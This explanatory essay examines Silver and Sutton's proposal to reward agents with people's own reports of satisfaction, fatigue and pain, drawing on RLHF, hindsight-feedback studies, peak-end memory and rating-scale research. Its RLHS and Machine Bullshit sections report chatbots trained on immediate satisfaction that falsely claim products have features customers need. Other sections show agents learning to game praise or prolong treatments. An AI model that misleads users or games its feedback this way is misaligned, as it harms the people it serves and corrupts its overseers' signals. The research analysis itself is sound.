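# Learning from people's own reports: how an agent can turn satisfaction, fatigue and discomfort into reward

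## Learning from reward and the proposal to use people's reports

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes what follows and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Over many repetitions it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Unlike supervised learning, which starts from examples that come with the right answers, reinforcement learning gives the agent only the reward, so whoever chooses the reward largely decides what the agent will learn to do.

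Choosing a reward is easy in a board game, because the rules determine who has won. It is much harder for an assistant that should help someone get fit or recover from an injury, because part of the result is how the person feels. No sensor measures that directly, but the person can be asked. In April 2025 the computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, that agents should draw some of their reward from what people say about their own enjoyment, tiredness or pain after the agent has acted. Silver, then at the AI company Google DeepMind, had worked on programs that learned to beat the best human players at Go and at the video game StarCraft II. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, and Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) is the field's standard textbook.

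### The basic terms, through a fitness assistant

For example, a fitness assistant with a single user might suggest a plan for the week every Sunday evening, such as three walks and a short strength session. The user mostly follows the plan, and a watch records their steps, heart rate and sleep. The next Sunday, before suggesting a new plan, the assistant asks the user to rate from 0 to 10 how satisfied they are with the week, how tired they are, and how much pain they have had.

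The assistant is the agent and each weekly plan is an action. The environment is everything outside the agent that its actions can affect or that supplies its observations. It includes the watch and the user, whose legs get sore and who answers the questions on Sunday. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, given what it has observed so far, and learning means changing that rule. A very crude policy would suggest a rest week whenever pain is above 5 and otherwise repeat the last plan. In a current system, the policy is more likely to be a neural network (a large mathematical function with many adjustable settings) that gives each possible plan a probability.

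The reward has to be a single number at each step, which here is a week. The assistant has six signals, three from the watch and three from the user, and they can conflict. For example, a week of hard training may raise the pain score along with the step count and the satisfaction score. For now, the reward is just the satisfaction score, and the other five signals are only observations.

An agent that chased the highest reward in the very next week would make a poor trainer. What it learns to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over time, in which later rewards usually count for less:

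G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

R₁ is the reward at the end of the first week, R₂ the reward at the end of the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. Suppose an easy plan would earn a satisfaction score of 7 every week for eight weeks. A plan that builds up strength would earn 5, 6 and 8 in the first three weeks, while the user gets used to unfamiliar exercises, and then 9 in each of the remaining five. With γ at 0.9, the return over the eight weeks is about 39.9 for the easy plan and 43.7 for the strength plan, so the agent should prefer the strength plan. With γ at 0.5, the easy plan has the higher return, 13.9 against 12.2, because the later weeks count for much less. The user's scores are the same in both calculations. By choosing γ, the designer decides, without asking the user, how much discomfort now a later benefit is worth.

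The agent cannot wait eight weeks before it judges a plan. Many methods therefore have it learn a value function, which gives the return it can expect from each situation if it keeps following its current policy. Say the assistant puts the value of "rested, no pain" at 60 and suggests a hard week. The user reports a satisfaction of 8 but also a sore knee, and the assistant puts the value of "sore knee" at only 45. This week is evidence that the starting situation was worth 8 + 0.9 × 45 = 48.5, so the agent lowers its estimate of 60 by some fraction of the gap. If the fraction is a tenth, the new estimate is 58.85. The estimate falls despite the good satisfaction score because the agent had already learned that sore knees lead to bad weeks. This procedure is called temporal-difference learning, which Sutton introduced in 1988.

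The agent can use such estimates to improve its policy in two common ways. It can keep a separate estimate for each plan in each situation and usually suggest the plan with the highest estimate, or it can adjust the probabilities of the plans directly, making a plan more likely when it turns out better than expected. Either way, it must sometimes try a plan whose result it does not know. This exploration takes only computing time in a simulator, but here the user has to do the exercises, and a weekly satisfaction rating gives the agent only 52 scores a year.

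### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, already turn people's opinions into reward through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model produces two or more answers to the same request, and a human rater marks the one they think best. The developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a second learned function that takes a request and an answer and returns a score. They adjust this model until the answers raters preferred tend to score higher than the others. The language model, now the agent, then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards answers with higher scores. This stage does not require raters, so a limited number of comparisons can supply reward for any number of new answers. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that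 RLHF has been very effective and has driven rapid progress.

To train the fitness assistant this way, one would show a professional trainer two weekly plans and ask which is better before anyone had tried either. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, meaning that a person judges an action before its consequences are known. They object that it limits what the agent can learn, since the agent has no way to discover a good plan that the raters underrate.

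### What Silver and Sutton proposed

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* is a preprint of a chapter for *Designing an Intelligence*, which Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, described as forthcoming from MIT Press. The chapter covers much more than rewards. Silver and Sutton expect agents to learn from one continuous stream of experience over months or years, whereas today's chatbots mostly have short conversations and carry little over from one to the next. They expect these agents to act through sensors and software as well as text, and to plan by predicting how their actions will affect the world. In one of their examples, which is close to the fitness assistant, a health agent with access to the user's wearable devices tracks sleep, activity and diet over many months and adjusts its advice to the long-term trend.

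Silver and Sutton want such agents to have grounded rewards, which a system computes from what happened in the environment after the agent acted. Many grounded signals involve no human opinion. A health assistant could use resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity levels, a language tutor could use exam results, and an agent looking for stronger materials could use the tensile strength that a simulator measures. But people are part of the environment too, so their reports can also serve as grounded signals. A user could say whether a cake was tasty, how tired exercise left them, or how much a headache hurts, and an assistant could use the answers to improve its recipes, fitness suggestions or medication recommendations. Silver and Sutton argue that such rewards "measure the consequence of the agent's actions", and that they should eventually produce better help than an expert who assesses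 the recipe, exercise programme or treatment in advance. They add in a footnote that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and its dealings with people are part of that experience.

The proposal still relies on people's judgments, but it changes when people give them and what they judge. A trainer who rates a plan 8 out of 10 is making a forecast, while a user who reports a fatigue of 8 the following Sunday is responding to something that has already happened to them.

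A single signal of this sort would not make a good assistant on its own. An agent that maximises step counts, for example, would not help someone who wants to learn Spanish. Silver and Sutton mention the hypothesis, which both defended in an earlier paper, that even one reward might be enough to produce broadly capable intelligence if the agent pursued it effectively in a complex environment. They concede, though, that an agent with one fixed signal does not seem like something a user could steer towards any goal they choose.

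They propose making the reward adjustable. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and output a single number, the reward. The user's stated goal would determine which signals the network selects and how it combines them. For "improve my fitness", it might return some function of heart rate, sleep duration and steps, and for "help me learn Spanish", it might return the user's exam results. While the agent learns, users could also report how satisfied they are, and the system would use those reports to fine-tune the network.

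For the fitness assistant, the procedure would work roughly like this. The user asks to get fitter, and the network starts with a reward based mostly on steps. The agent learns that long daily walks raise this reward and suggests more and more of them. After two months the user walks 14,000 steps a day, up from 6,000, but satisfaction has dropped from 8 to 4 and pain has risen to 6. The system then changes the network so that weeks like these bring less reward, perhaps by giving steps less weight and sleep more. The agent keeps learning from the new reward and changes its plans accordingly.

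Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, with the user's feedback as the top-level goal and the grounded signals below it. They hope that a small amount of human data will support a large amount of autonomous learning. This is plausible in terms of the amount of data, since the agent can learn from the watch's readings day and night while the user only has to give feedback occasionally.

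Silver and Sutton use people's reports in two ways but do not explain how the two fit together. In the passage about the cake and the headache, the report is the reward. In the passage about the neural network, satisfaction is used to correct the function that computes the reward. The fitness reward they give as an example includes heart rate, sleep and steps, but no report. A designer could do both by feeding fatigue and pain scores into the network and using satisfaction only to correct it. This seems a fair reading of what they had in mind, since the network's input includes the agent's interactions with the user.

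### A sketch without an experiment

Silver and Sutton say that they are only sketching one approach and that others may work as well. They report no experiment with it. They give no design for the network, no rule for how much a satisfaction score of 4 should change it, and no estimate of how many reports would be enough.

In the successes that Silver and Sutton cite, the reward never depended on what a person said about how they felt, and in most of them the agent could practise in a simulator as often as needed. Their examples include Go, chess, poker, several video games, a robot hand that solves a Rubik's cube, the cooling of data centres, and AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems. AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written, then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system. Compared with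 a hundred million proofs, 52 satisfaction scores a year is very little data, and the scores are noisier. Silver and Sutton acknowledge part of this gap. They write that earlier reinforcement learning mastered closed problems with precisely defined rewards but never moved on to open-ended problems with many ill-defined ones. They think this is now possible because agents have begun to operate computers much as people do and reinforcement learning has begun to work on open-ended reasoning. These developments give an agent more to do and observe, but they do not make a user's reports more frequent or more reliable.

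They also claim that the adjustable reward makes the agent safer. An agent could recognise that its behaviour is causing concern or distress and change course, and people could gradually correct a badly chosen reward. They illustrate this with the thought experiment of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Signs of human concern would lead to a change in its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". The argument also depends on the reports continuing to reflect how people actually fare, and an agent that is rewarded through reports may find the reports easier to change than the outcomes.

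Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, which intends to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). Sutton left the startup Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found Oak Lab with his collaborator Khurram Javed. According to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026), they want to build an agent that learns continuously while it runs and draws roughly as much power as a human brain, about 20 watts. As of early October 2026, neither company was known to have published a system that learns from users' reports.

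## What a user's report measures

Silver and Sutton make their case for people's reports in a few paragraphs and never set it out as a formal argument. It seems to come to this:

Premise 1: When developers train a language model on human preferences, people judge its actions before anyone knows the consequences.

Premise 2: An agent that learns from such judgements cannot discover strategies that the raters undervalue.

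Premise 3: A report that a person makes after the agent has acted measures the consequences of the action.

Conclusion: An agent that learns from such reports should eventually help people better than one that learns from experts' advance verdicts.

Premise 3 carries most of the weight, because an agent gains little by waiting for reports that do not track what happened to people.

### Judgements that come too early

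Premise 1 fits an expert reviewing a treatment plan well, but it does not fit every task. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture for his course on RLHF, shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Someone who reads both and prefers the second has already had the experience a poem is meant to give, so their preference is closer to a report that a cake tasted good than to a forecast about a fitness plan.

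Feedback from users can have the opposite problem. Suppose a chatbot tells a person with frequent headaches to cut down on painkillers for a month, and the person gives the answer a thumbs-up. This looks like a grounded reward because the user is part of the agent's environment and responded after the agent acted. But the user has not followed the advice yet. They know whether the answer was clear and reassuring, but can only guess whether the headaches will go away. As a measure of treatment, the thumbs-up is a prejudgement, and it comes from someone who probably knows less medicine than the expert whose verdict Silver and Sutton want to replace. To be grounded, a report has to come after the consequence the designer cares about, not just after the agent's action.

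A rating from someone who has seen the outcome is harder to classify. Suppose a physiotherapist looks at eight weeks of a patient's pain scores and rates the exercise plan 3 out of 10. This expert knows the consequences, so the rating is not a prejudgement in Silver and Sutton's sense. It is not quite the patient's report either, since the physiotherapist may care more about mobility and the patient more about sleeping through the night. The rating still seems closer to a grounded reward than the thumbs-up does.

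### How badly experts misjudge in advance

To illustrate the reasoning behind Premise 2, suppose experts give plan A a score of 8 and plan B a score of 5, while the people who follow the plans would report 5 for A and 8 for B. The reward model learns the experts' scores, so training makes the agent more likely to choose plan A. Exploration does not help, because the reward model returns 5 each time the agent tries plan B. Silver and Sutton call this an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance.

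Lambert points out that people can reliably say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. An agent can therefore outperform all its raters, provided they recognise good work. Random errors also matter less as the number of raters grows, because they tend to cancel out. Errors that most raters share remain, and their size depends on the task.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, measured this error for research ideas. In an earlier study, experts had scored ideas for language-processing projects, some written by human researchers and some by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea, spending 103 hours on average. Another 58 experts then reviewed the code and the resulting papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

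Before the experiments, the AI system's ideas scored an average of 6.0 out of 10 for expected effectiveness, and the human ideas scored 4.8. After the experiments, the AI system's ideas scored 4.1 and the human ideas still scored 4.8. The difference between the two changes was statistically significant, but 43 projects were too few to show that the human ideas were better in the end. Scores from before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for excitement about the AI system's ideas, the correlation was moderately negative.

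This supports Premise 2 in an unexpected way. Silver and Sutton worry that raters will underrate good plans, whereas Si and colleagues mostly found weak ideas that had been overrated. Either error rewards the wrong action, and an agent trained on the first set of scores would learn to write ideas that sound effective. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model by now, but the finding concerns the reviewers more than the model. Even experts find it hard to predict which research ideas will work, so advance ratings may be much more accurate for something like a cake recipe.

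### Experiments with hindsight feedback

If early judgements mislead an agent, asking the same people a little later should help. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with shopping chatbots in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). For example, a customer choosing among three televisions wants the cheapest one with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see the table of their features, so the customer has to ask about them, and then buys a television or leaves.

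Liang and colleagues scored the outcome with a formula that did not depend on anyone's opinion, and they call this score the true utility. Leaving without a purchase scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price at which the feature was available, divided by the price the customer paid. In one of their examples, two of the televisions had 8K resolution, at $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the first would score 1 and buying the second 0.77.

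In training, a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated all the customers. Each customer visited two shops, made a decision in each and said which shop had given better service. In one condition, customers answered straight after the conversations. In the other, which Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight, they first learned whether the product they had bought met the requirement. The researchers used 10,000 such comparisons to train each of the smaller models that served as chatbots.

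The chatbots trained on immediate feedback learned to please customers by misleading them. When Llama-2-7B was trained on this feedback with a reward model and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, its average satisfaction rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average true utility was −0.71, so most customers must have bought something that did not meet their requirement. With partial hindsight, the rating was only 0.41, but the utility was 0.18. A second training method, which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model, gave a utility of −0.51 with immediate feedback and 0.18 with partial hindsight. In the television example, the chatbot trained this way on immediate feedback recommended the third set, at $1,010, and claimed that it had 8K resolution, although the table listed its resolution as "not specified". The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended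 the set at $1,438.

Liang and colleagues explain the difference through two ways of valuing the same conversation:

foresight value = the utility the customer expects, given what they believe after the conversation

hindsight value = the utility to expect, given a model of the world that does not depend on the conversation

Suppose a television with unlisted resolution has a 20% chance of being 8K and, if it is 8K, is the cheapest suitable set. Buying it is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. If the chatbot persuades the customer that the chance is 95%, the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The chatbot has raised its reward by 1.5 without changing the television. Exaggeration cannot raise the hindsight value in this way, because the chatbot's words do not affect the simulated television. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate. When they replaced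 the large simulator with the chatbot's own, much smaller model, the utility was still positive, at 0.12.

They then tested two finished chatbots, both based on Llama-3-8B, on 200 people recruited online. Each participant had one shopping task and rated the service twice from 1 to 5, once right after deciding and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then keep the product or return it.

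| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before the outcome, participants were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots, so a developer who collected only the first rating would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the first rating did not correlate significantly with true utility.

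This is good evidence that it matters when people are asked, but the study differs considerably from what Silver and Sutton propose. The median participant finished in under five minutes, and nobody received a television. Participants only read on a screen that the product did or did not meet a requirement, whereas a user of the fitness assistant would have lived with a sore knee for a week. The training data also came from a simulated customer. Liang and colleagues compared its choices with people's in only ten scenarios, though its preferred shop matched the majority's choice every time.

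In a follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the same group varied the information the misleading chatbots had about the cheapest product and recorded what they claimed. When the table did not list the feature that the customer wanted, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before training on immediate satisfaction and in 84.5% afterwards. When the table listed the feature as absent, the figure rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The group also used multiple-choice questions to estimate the probability the model assigned to the product having the feature. They concluded that the model had mostly stopped basing its claims on the facts, although training had not made it much more confused about them. The follow-up used models from the first study, so it explains the earlier result but does not independently replicate it.

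*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses a form of hindsight that is easier to obtain, the user's next message. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets something longer, and complains. The method gives the language model both the original request and the complaint, then recalculates the probability of each word in its earlier answer. Words whose probability has fallen probably contributed to the mistake, so training makes them less likely in future. This works for mistakes the user notices at once. But the person with headaches will usually send their next message before they have followed the advice, so that message has the same weakness as the thumbs-up.

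### Consequences that a later report misses

A user who eats a cake and says it was delicious is reporting a consequence that has already happened, as Premise 3 requires. If the assistant recommends such a cake every day, it may harm the user's health while the taste score stays high. The report accurately measures taste, but not the assistant's other effects on the user. Asking later would help only if the user had noticed the harm by then and connected it with the cake.

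*RLHS* includes a mathematical result about how long one has to wait. Suppose someone compares two policies by adding up their discounted rewards over N further steps, and ignores everything later. The difference between the two totals can then be wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. For the fitness assistant, with weekly rewards from 0 to 10 and γ at 0.9, the possible error after 8 weeks is 38.7, almost as large as the whole return of 39.9 that the easy plan earned over eight weeks. After 52 weeks it is below 0.4. A year of reports would therefore seem to be enough, but mainly because the formula gives later consequences almost no weight. With the same γ, heart disease ten years from now would make practically no difference to the return.

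People also cannot report on what the agent did not offer them. Liang and colleagues describe a case in which a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 model did, and the customer bought it. The customer then learned that its racks were adjustable and had no reason to complain. The true utility was 0.81 because a suitable dishwasher was available for less, but only someone who had seen the whole product table could know that. Liang and colleagues also trained chatbots with oracle hindsight, in which the simulated customer sees all the information. Real users rarely have all the information. Someone who recovers from an injury in twelve weeks may be satisfied without knowing that another plan would have taken eight.

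### Pain as it happens and pain as people remember it

A person may rate the same experience differently depending on when someone asks. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguish instant utility, which is how good or bad a moment feels, from remembered utility, which is how good or bad the whole episode seems afterwards. They also define total utility, which nobody reports directly and an observer computes from the record of moments. They derive the computation from a few conditions, for example that adding a neutral period at the end should leave the total unchanged and that making any moment worse should never improve it. Under these conditions, total utility is the sum over time of a value that the observer assigns to each moment.

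People's memories of an experience differ from this sum. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, asked 154 patients to rate their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. Afterwards the patients judged the total amount of pain. These judgements depended strongly on the worst moment and on the last three minutes. The procedures lasted from four minutes to over an hour, but patients did not remember the long ones as especially unpleasant. Psychologists call this pattern the peak-end rule, and a simple version averages the ratings of the worst and last moments.

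This can lead an agent to do the wrong thing. Suppose a short treatment causes pain of 2, 5 and 8 in three successive minutes. A longer treatment causes the same pain, followed by two more minutes at 4 and 2.

| | Short treatment | Long treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Pain each minute | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8, 4, 2 |
| Total pain | 15 | 21 |
| Mean pain per minute | 5 | 4.2 |
| Mean of peak and end | 8 | 5 |

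The long treatment includes all the pain of the short one and more. But if the patient's memory follows the peak-end rule and the reward is the negative of the remembered pain, the short treatment earns −8 and the long one −5, so the agent learns to prolong the treatment. It also has no reason to relieve pain in the middle. Lowering the second minute from 5 to 1 would cut the total pain of the short treatment from 15 to 11, but the remembered pain would still be 8.

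Momentary reports avoid this mistake only if the designer adds them up. The mean pain per minute is also lower for the long treatment, so an agent rewarded for a low mean would prolong it. Designers can easily make this error because averaging readings looks like a harmless way to reduce noise.

In *Memories of Colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or a longer one. In the longer procedure, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for a short time at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. Patients rated the final moments of the longer procedure at 1.7 out of 10 for pain, against 2.5 for the ordinary one. They rated the whole experience at 4.4 for unpleasantness, against 4.9. This effect is much smaller than the one in the worked example.

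The patients who had the longer procedure were also somewhat more likely to come back for another colonoscopy later. This makes remembered pain harder to dismiss as an error, because it affects what people do next, and a missed examination can mean a missed cancer. A doctor might reasonably think three more uncomfortable minutes are worth it for the patient's health, and can explain this to the patient beforehand. But an agent that has only learned that longer treatments bring higher reward would prolong them even for patients who will never need another examination.

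The pain score that the fitness assistant collects on Sunday is the user's memory of seven days. If the peak-end rule held over a week, the agent could improve this score by moving the hard session from Saturday to Monday, even if the total pain stayed the same. It is not clear that the rule holds over such periods. *A Test of the Peak-End Rule with Extended Autobiographical Events* (Kemp, Burt and Furneaux, 2008) compared students' daily happiness ratings on holiday with what they later remembered. The peak and the end did not predict the memories especially well, and happiness on the most memorable or unusual day predicted them better.

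Patients' weekly ratings of pain and fatigue are informative. In *The Accuracy of Pain and Fatigue Items across Different Reporting Periods*, Broderick and colleagues (2008) compared them with ratings that people with rheumatic diseases gave several times a day. The weekly ratings were higher than the average of the momentary ones, but the two correlated closely. The correlation mostly means that patients in more pain gave higher weekly scores. The fitness assistant has a harder task because it has to distinguish a good week from a slightly worse one for the same person.

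An agent could ask every hour, but that would annoy many users, and they would skip some of the questions. For satisfaction, asking more often may not help. A learner judges whether six months of Spanish lessons were worthwhile by considering them as a whole, so adding up how the learner felt in each lesson would not give the answer. The agent should probably ask about pain and fatigue close to when they occur and about satisfaction afterwards, and treat them as different measurements.

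### The spacing of the scale

A designer who adds up scores has to assume that the steps between them are equal, so that going from 2 to 3 is as much of an improvement as going from 7 to 8. Users can't check this when they answer. Their scores may be ordinal, meaning that a higher number indicates more satisfaction but the size of the gap between two scores has no fixed meaning. The return from the first section adds weekly satisfaction scores, so it depends on the size of those gaps.

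For example, suppose plan A earns satisfaction scores of 5, 5, 5 and 5 over four weeks and plan B earns 2, 3, 6 and 8. Plan A has the higher mean, 5 against 4.75. But if the steps near the top of the scale are larger for this user, so that an 8 should count as 12 while scores up to 6 stay the same, plan B has the higher mean, 5.75 against 5. Changing the numbers assigned to the user's answers reverses the ranking of the plans, even though the answers and their order stay the same.

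Bond and Lang (2019) show how general this problem is in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*. Surveys often ask people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy, and economists then compare the averages of two groups. The comparison is safe only if the same group has the higher average under every renumbering that keeps the answers in order. For the numbers people report, this requires one group to have at least as large a share of its answers at or above every point on the scale as the other group. Plan B would pass this test against plan A if it had received 5, 5, 6 and 8.

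Bond and Lang add that passing the test on the reported answers is still not enough. Each answer covers a range of feelings, since "pretty happy" includes people who are nearly very happy and others who are only just managing. Researchers therefore usually assume that the underlying happiness follows a bell curve. If two groups have bell curves of different widths, some relabelling will always reverse their averages. One can see why from the formula for a relabelling that stretches the top of the scale. If happiness X has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of e^(cX) is

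e^(cμ + c²σ²/2)

The larger the constant c, the more the spread of happiness matters relative to the mean. Suppose one group has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 2. With c at 0.5, their relabelled averages are about 13.8 and 15.6, so the group that was less happy on average now has the higher average. A relabelling that stretches the bottom of the scale instead favours the group with less spread. Bond and Lang applied such relabellings to nine well-known findings about happiness and concluded that none of them held without further assumptions.

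Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, argue that many reversals would require people to use the scale in an implausibly uneven way. That seems right for large differences, such as between a plan with scores around 8 and one with scores around 3. The problem is more serious when a steady plan and a variable one have similar average scores. An agent that optimises its policy will face many such choices, and it will consistently favour one kind of plan because of an assumption about the spacing of the scale that nobody has checked.

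Another possibility is to ask the user only which of two weeks was better. RLHF uses comparisons of this kind, and Lambert describes the statistical model behind them, published by Bradley and Terry in 1952. It gives each option a score r and assumes that

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The gap between the scores is 1.1 if people prefer A 75% of the time and 2.2 if they prefer it 90% of the time. The user no longer has to choose a number, but the gap now measures how consistently people prefer A rather than how much better A is. Someone who always prefers a slightly shorter walk would produce a larger gap than someone torn between two very different plans. A single user also lives through each week only once, so the assistant cannot observe how often they would prefer A.

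A user's report also depends on the form of the question. Lambert compares two scales for rating a pair of answers. A five-point scale lets raters call the answers equal, while an eight-point scale, used for an early version of the chatbot Claude, makes them lean one way. If a user rated two about equally good weeks on the eight-point scale, they would still have to favor one, and the agent would learn from that preference. A score also leaves out the user's reasons. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post in reply to Silver and Sutton, objects that they neglect how much people learn from one another through language. The fitness assistant can learn which exercise to change from "My knee hurts when I walk downstairs", but with only a pain score of 6, it has to find out by trial and error.

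### When the same number changes its meaning

People get used to changes in their circumstances. In *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims*, Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978) interviewed 22 people who had won large sums and 22 who had not. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.0 on average and the others at 3.8, a difference that was not significant. The winners also took less pleasure in everyday things such as talking with a friend. Adaptation was not always complete, since 29 people paralysed in accidents averaged only 3.0. The study was small and did not follow the same people over time, but later research has confirmed that people often adapt at least partly.

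For an agent, adaptation means that the reward for the same result can change. A user who was delighted to walk for half an hour without pain in March may rate the same walk a 6 in June. The assistant would then conclude that its plan has stopped working and try something else, possibly something riskier. A user with persistent pain may instead come to rate the same pain a 4 rather than a 7, and the assistant would wrongly attribute the improvement to its exercises.

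The fall from 7 to 4 has two possible explanations, which call for different responses. The pain may bother the user less, in which case the report is right. Or the user may feel the same but have changed their idea of what a 7 is, perhaps after a much worse week. Sprangers and Schwartz (1999), in *Integrating Response Shift into Health-Related Quality of Life Research*, call such a change in a patient's internal standards recalibration. One way to detect it is to ask the user to rate the first week again by today's standards. If they rated that week 7 at the time and rate it 4 now, their standard has probably changed. But the second rating depends on the user's memory, which can be inaccurate.

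A reporting habit that stays the same does much less harm than one that changes. Some people avoid the ends of any scale, and others treat 10 as the worst pain they have ever had, which may be childbirth for one person and a sprained ankle for another. If a user never goes above 8, the assistant can still learn which plans they prefer, as long as better weeks keep getting higher scores. These habits become a serious problem when a system adds up the scores of different people. With a single user, the danger is that their standard drifts while the agent is learning, and the agent's own behaviour may be the cause. An assistant that keeps telling its user to expect some pain might get lower pain scores without making the exercises any gentler.

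## Turning a report into a training signal

A user's answer does not by itself determine how the learning algorithm should change the policy. Suppose the fitness assistant replaces a hard Tuesday run with a swim and the user replies "better", which the software stores as +1. The +1 could be an amount of reward, like points in a game. It could also be a grade for the swim, or mean only that the swim was better than what the assistant usually suggests. The designer has to choose an interpretation in advance, and the agent may learn quite different plans from the same replies depending on that choice.

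### Feedback as reward to add up

The most direct approach puts the feedback in place of the reward and has the agent maximise its sum over time. After each step, the agent corrects its value estimate for the situation it was in:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [h + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here, s is that situation, s′ is the next one, h is the feedback and α is the fraction of the gap that the agent closes. This calculation, with a satisfaction score as h, lowered the value of "rested, no pain" from 60 to 58.85.

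Using feedback as reward goes wrong when people praise improvement. Suppose a user's weekly satisfaction starts at 4. The user gives +1 whenever it rises to 6 and says nothing when it holds steady or falls, which the software counts as 0. The agent can then earn more reward by letting satisfaction repeatedly fall and recover than by keeping it at 6.

| | Plan that stays good | Plan that swings |
|---|---|---|
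| Satisfaction over eight weeks | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6, 4, 6, 4, 6, 4, 6, 4 |
| Praise each week | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Total praise | 1 | 4 |
| Mean satisfaction | 6 | 5 |

The agent can learn this without planning it, by finding through trial and error that an exhausting week followed by an easy one brings more praise than two good weeks. A lower discount factor doesn't help much, because once satisfaction is at 6, staying there earns nothing further, so swinging is better for any γ above 0. Criticism would help if it were strong enough. If the user gave −1 for every decline, the swinging plan would total 0 and the steady plan 1, but at −0.5 the swinging plan would still come out ahead, with a total of 2.

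People give feedback that an agent could exploit in this way. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to help train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. Participants saw single moves and responded to each on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats, which the researchers coded from −1 to 1. For a six-step loop that led towards the house and back through the garden to the start, the responses added up to +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 participants. A dog that maximised its reward would therefore have kept walking in circles. 92% of participants thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, so most were not assuming that dogs are short-sighted.

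In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. Following a script, the dog mastered the task and then walked the loop on the last day. The total was smaller this time, at +0.67, but still positive for 24 of the 37. Ho and colleagues conclude that people mostly use rewards and punishments to comment on what the learner has just done, and do not expect the learner to collect rewards for their own sake.

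Telling users to think harder about their feedback might not solve this, because experts make similar mistakes. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox describes an agent that should reach a goal and earns 1 for each step towards it and 0 otherwise. The agent can earn more by stepping back and forth than by reaching the goal. In a study Knox describes, 83% of reinforcement learning experts chose rewards by ranking situations from best to worst, and they reasoned poorly about how those rewards would add up.

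Knox and Stone (2014) pointed out in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that designers of systems that learn from human feedback had mostly avoided the problem by making their agents short-sighted. Values of γ below 0.9 are rare when a program computes the reward, but these systems had used values such as 0.7 and 0.75. One that controlled a prosthetic arm used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so feedback one second ahead counted only about 13% as much as immediate feedback.

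Knox and Stone also found a setting where adding up feedback works better. If a task ends at the goal and trainers give mostly praise, a far-sighted agent has reason to avoid the goal, since praise stops there. When they let the task continue after the goal, agents could learn well with little discounting. A fitness assistant's task also has no fixed end, which is encouraging, but the swing between 4 and 6 would work just as well in such a task.

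### Feedback as a grade to predict

If people are grading actions, an agent can learn to predict the grade and choose the action with the highest prediction, without adding anything up. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, developed this approach, whose name stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. In its simplest form, the agent describes each possible action by a list of numbers x and predicts the grade as a weighted sum ĥ = w·x. When a grade h arrives, the agent adjusts the weights:

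w ← w + α (h − ĥ) x

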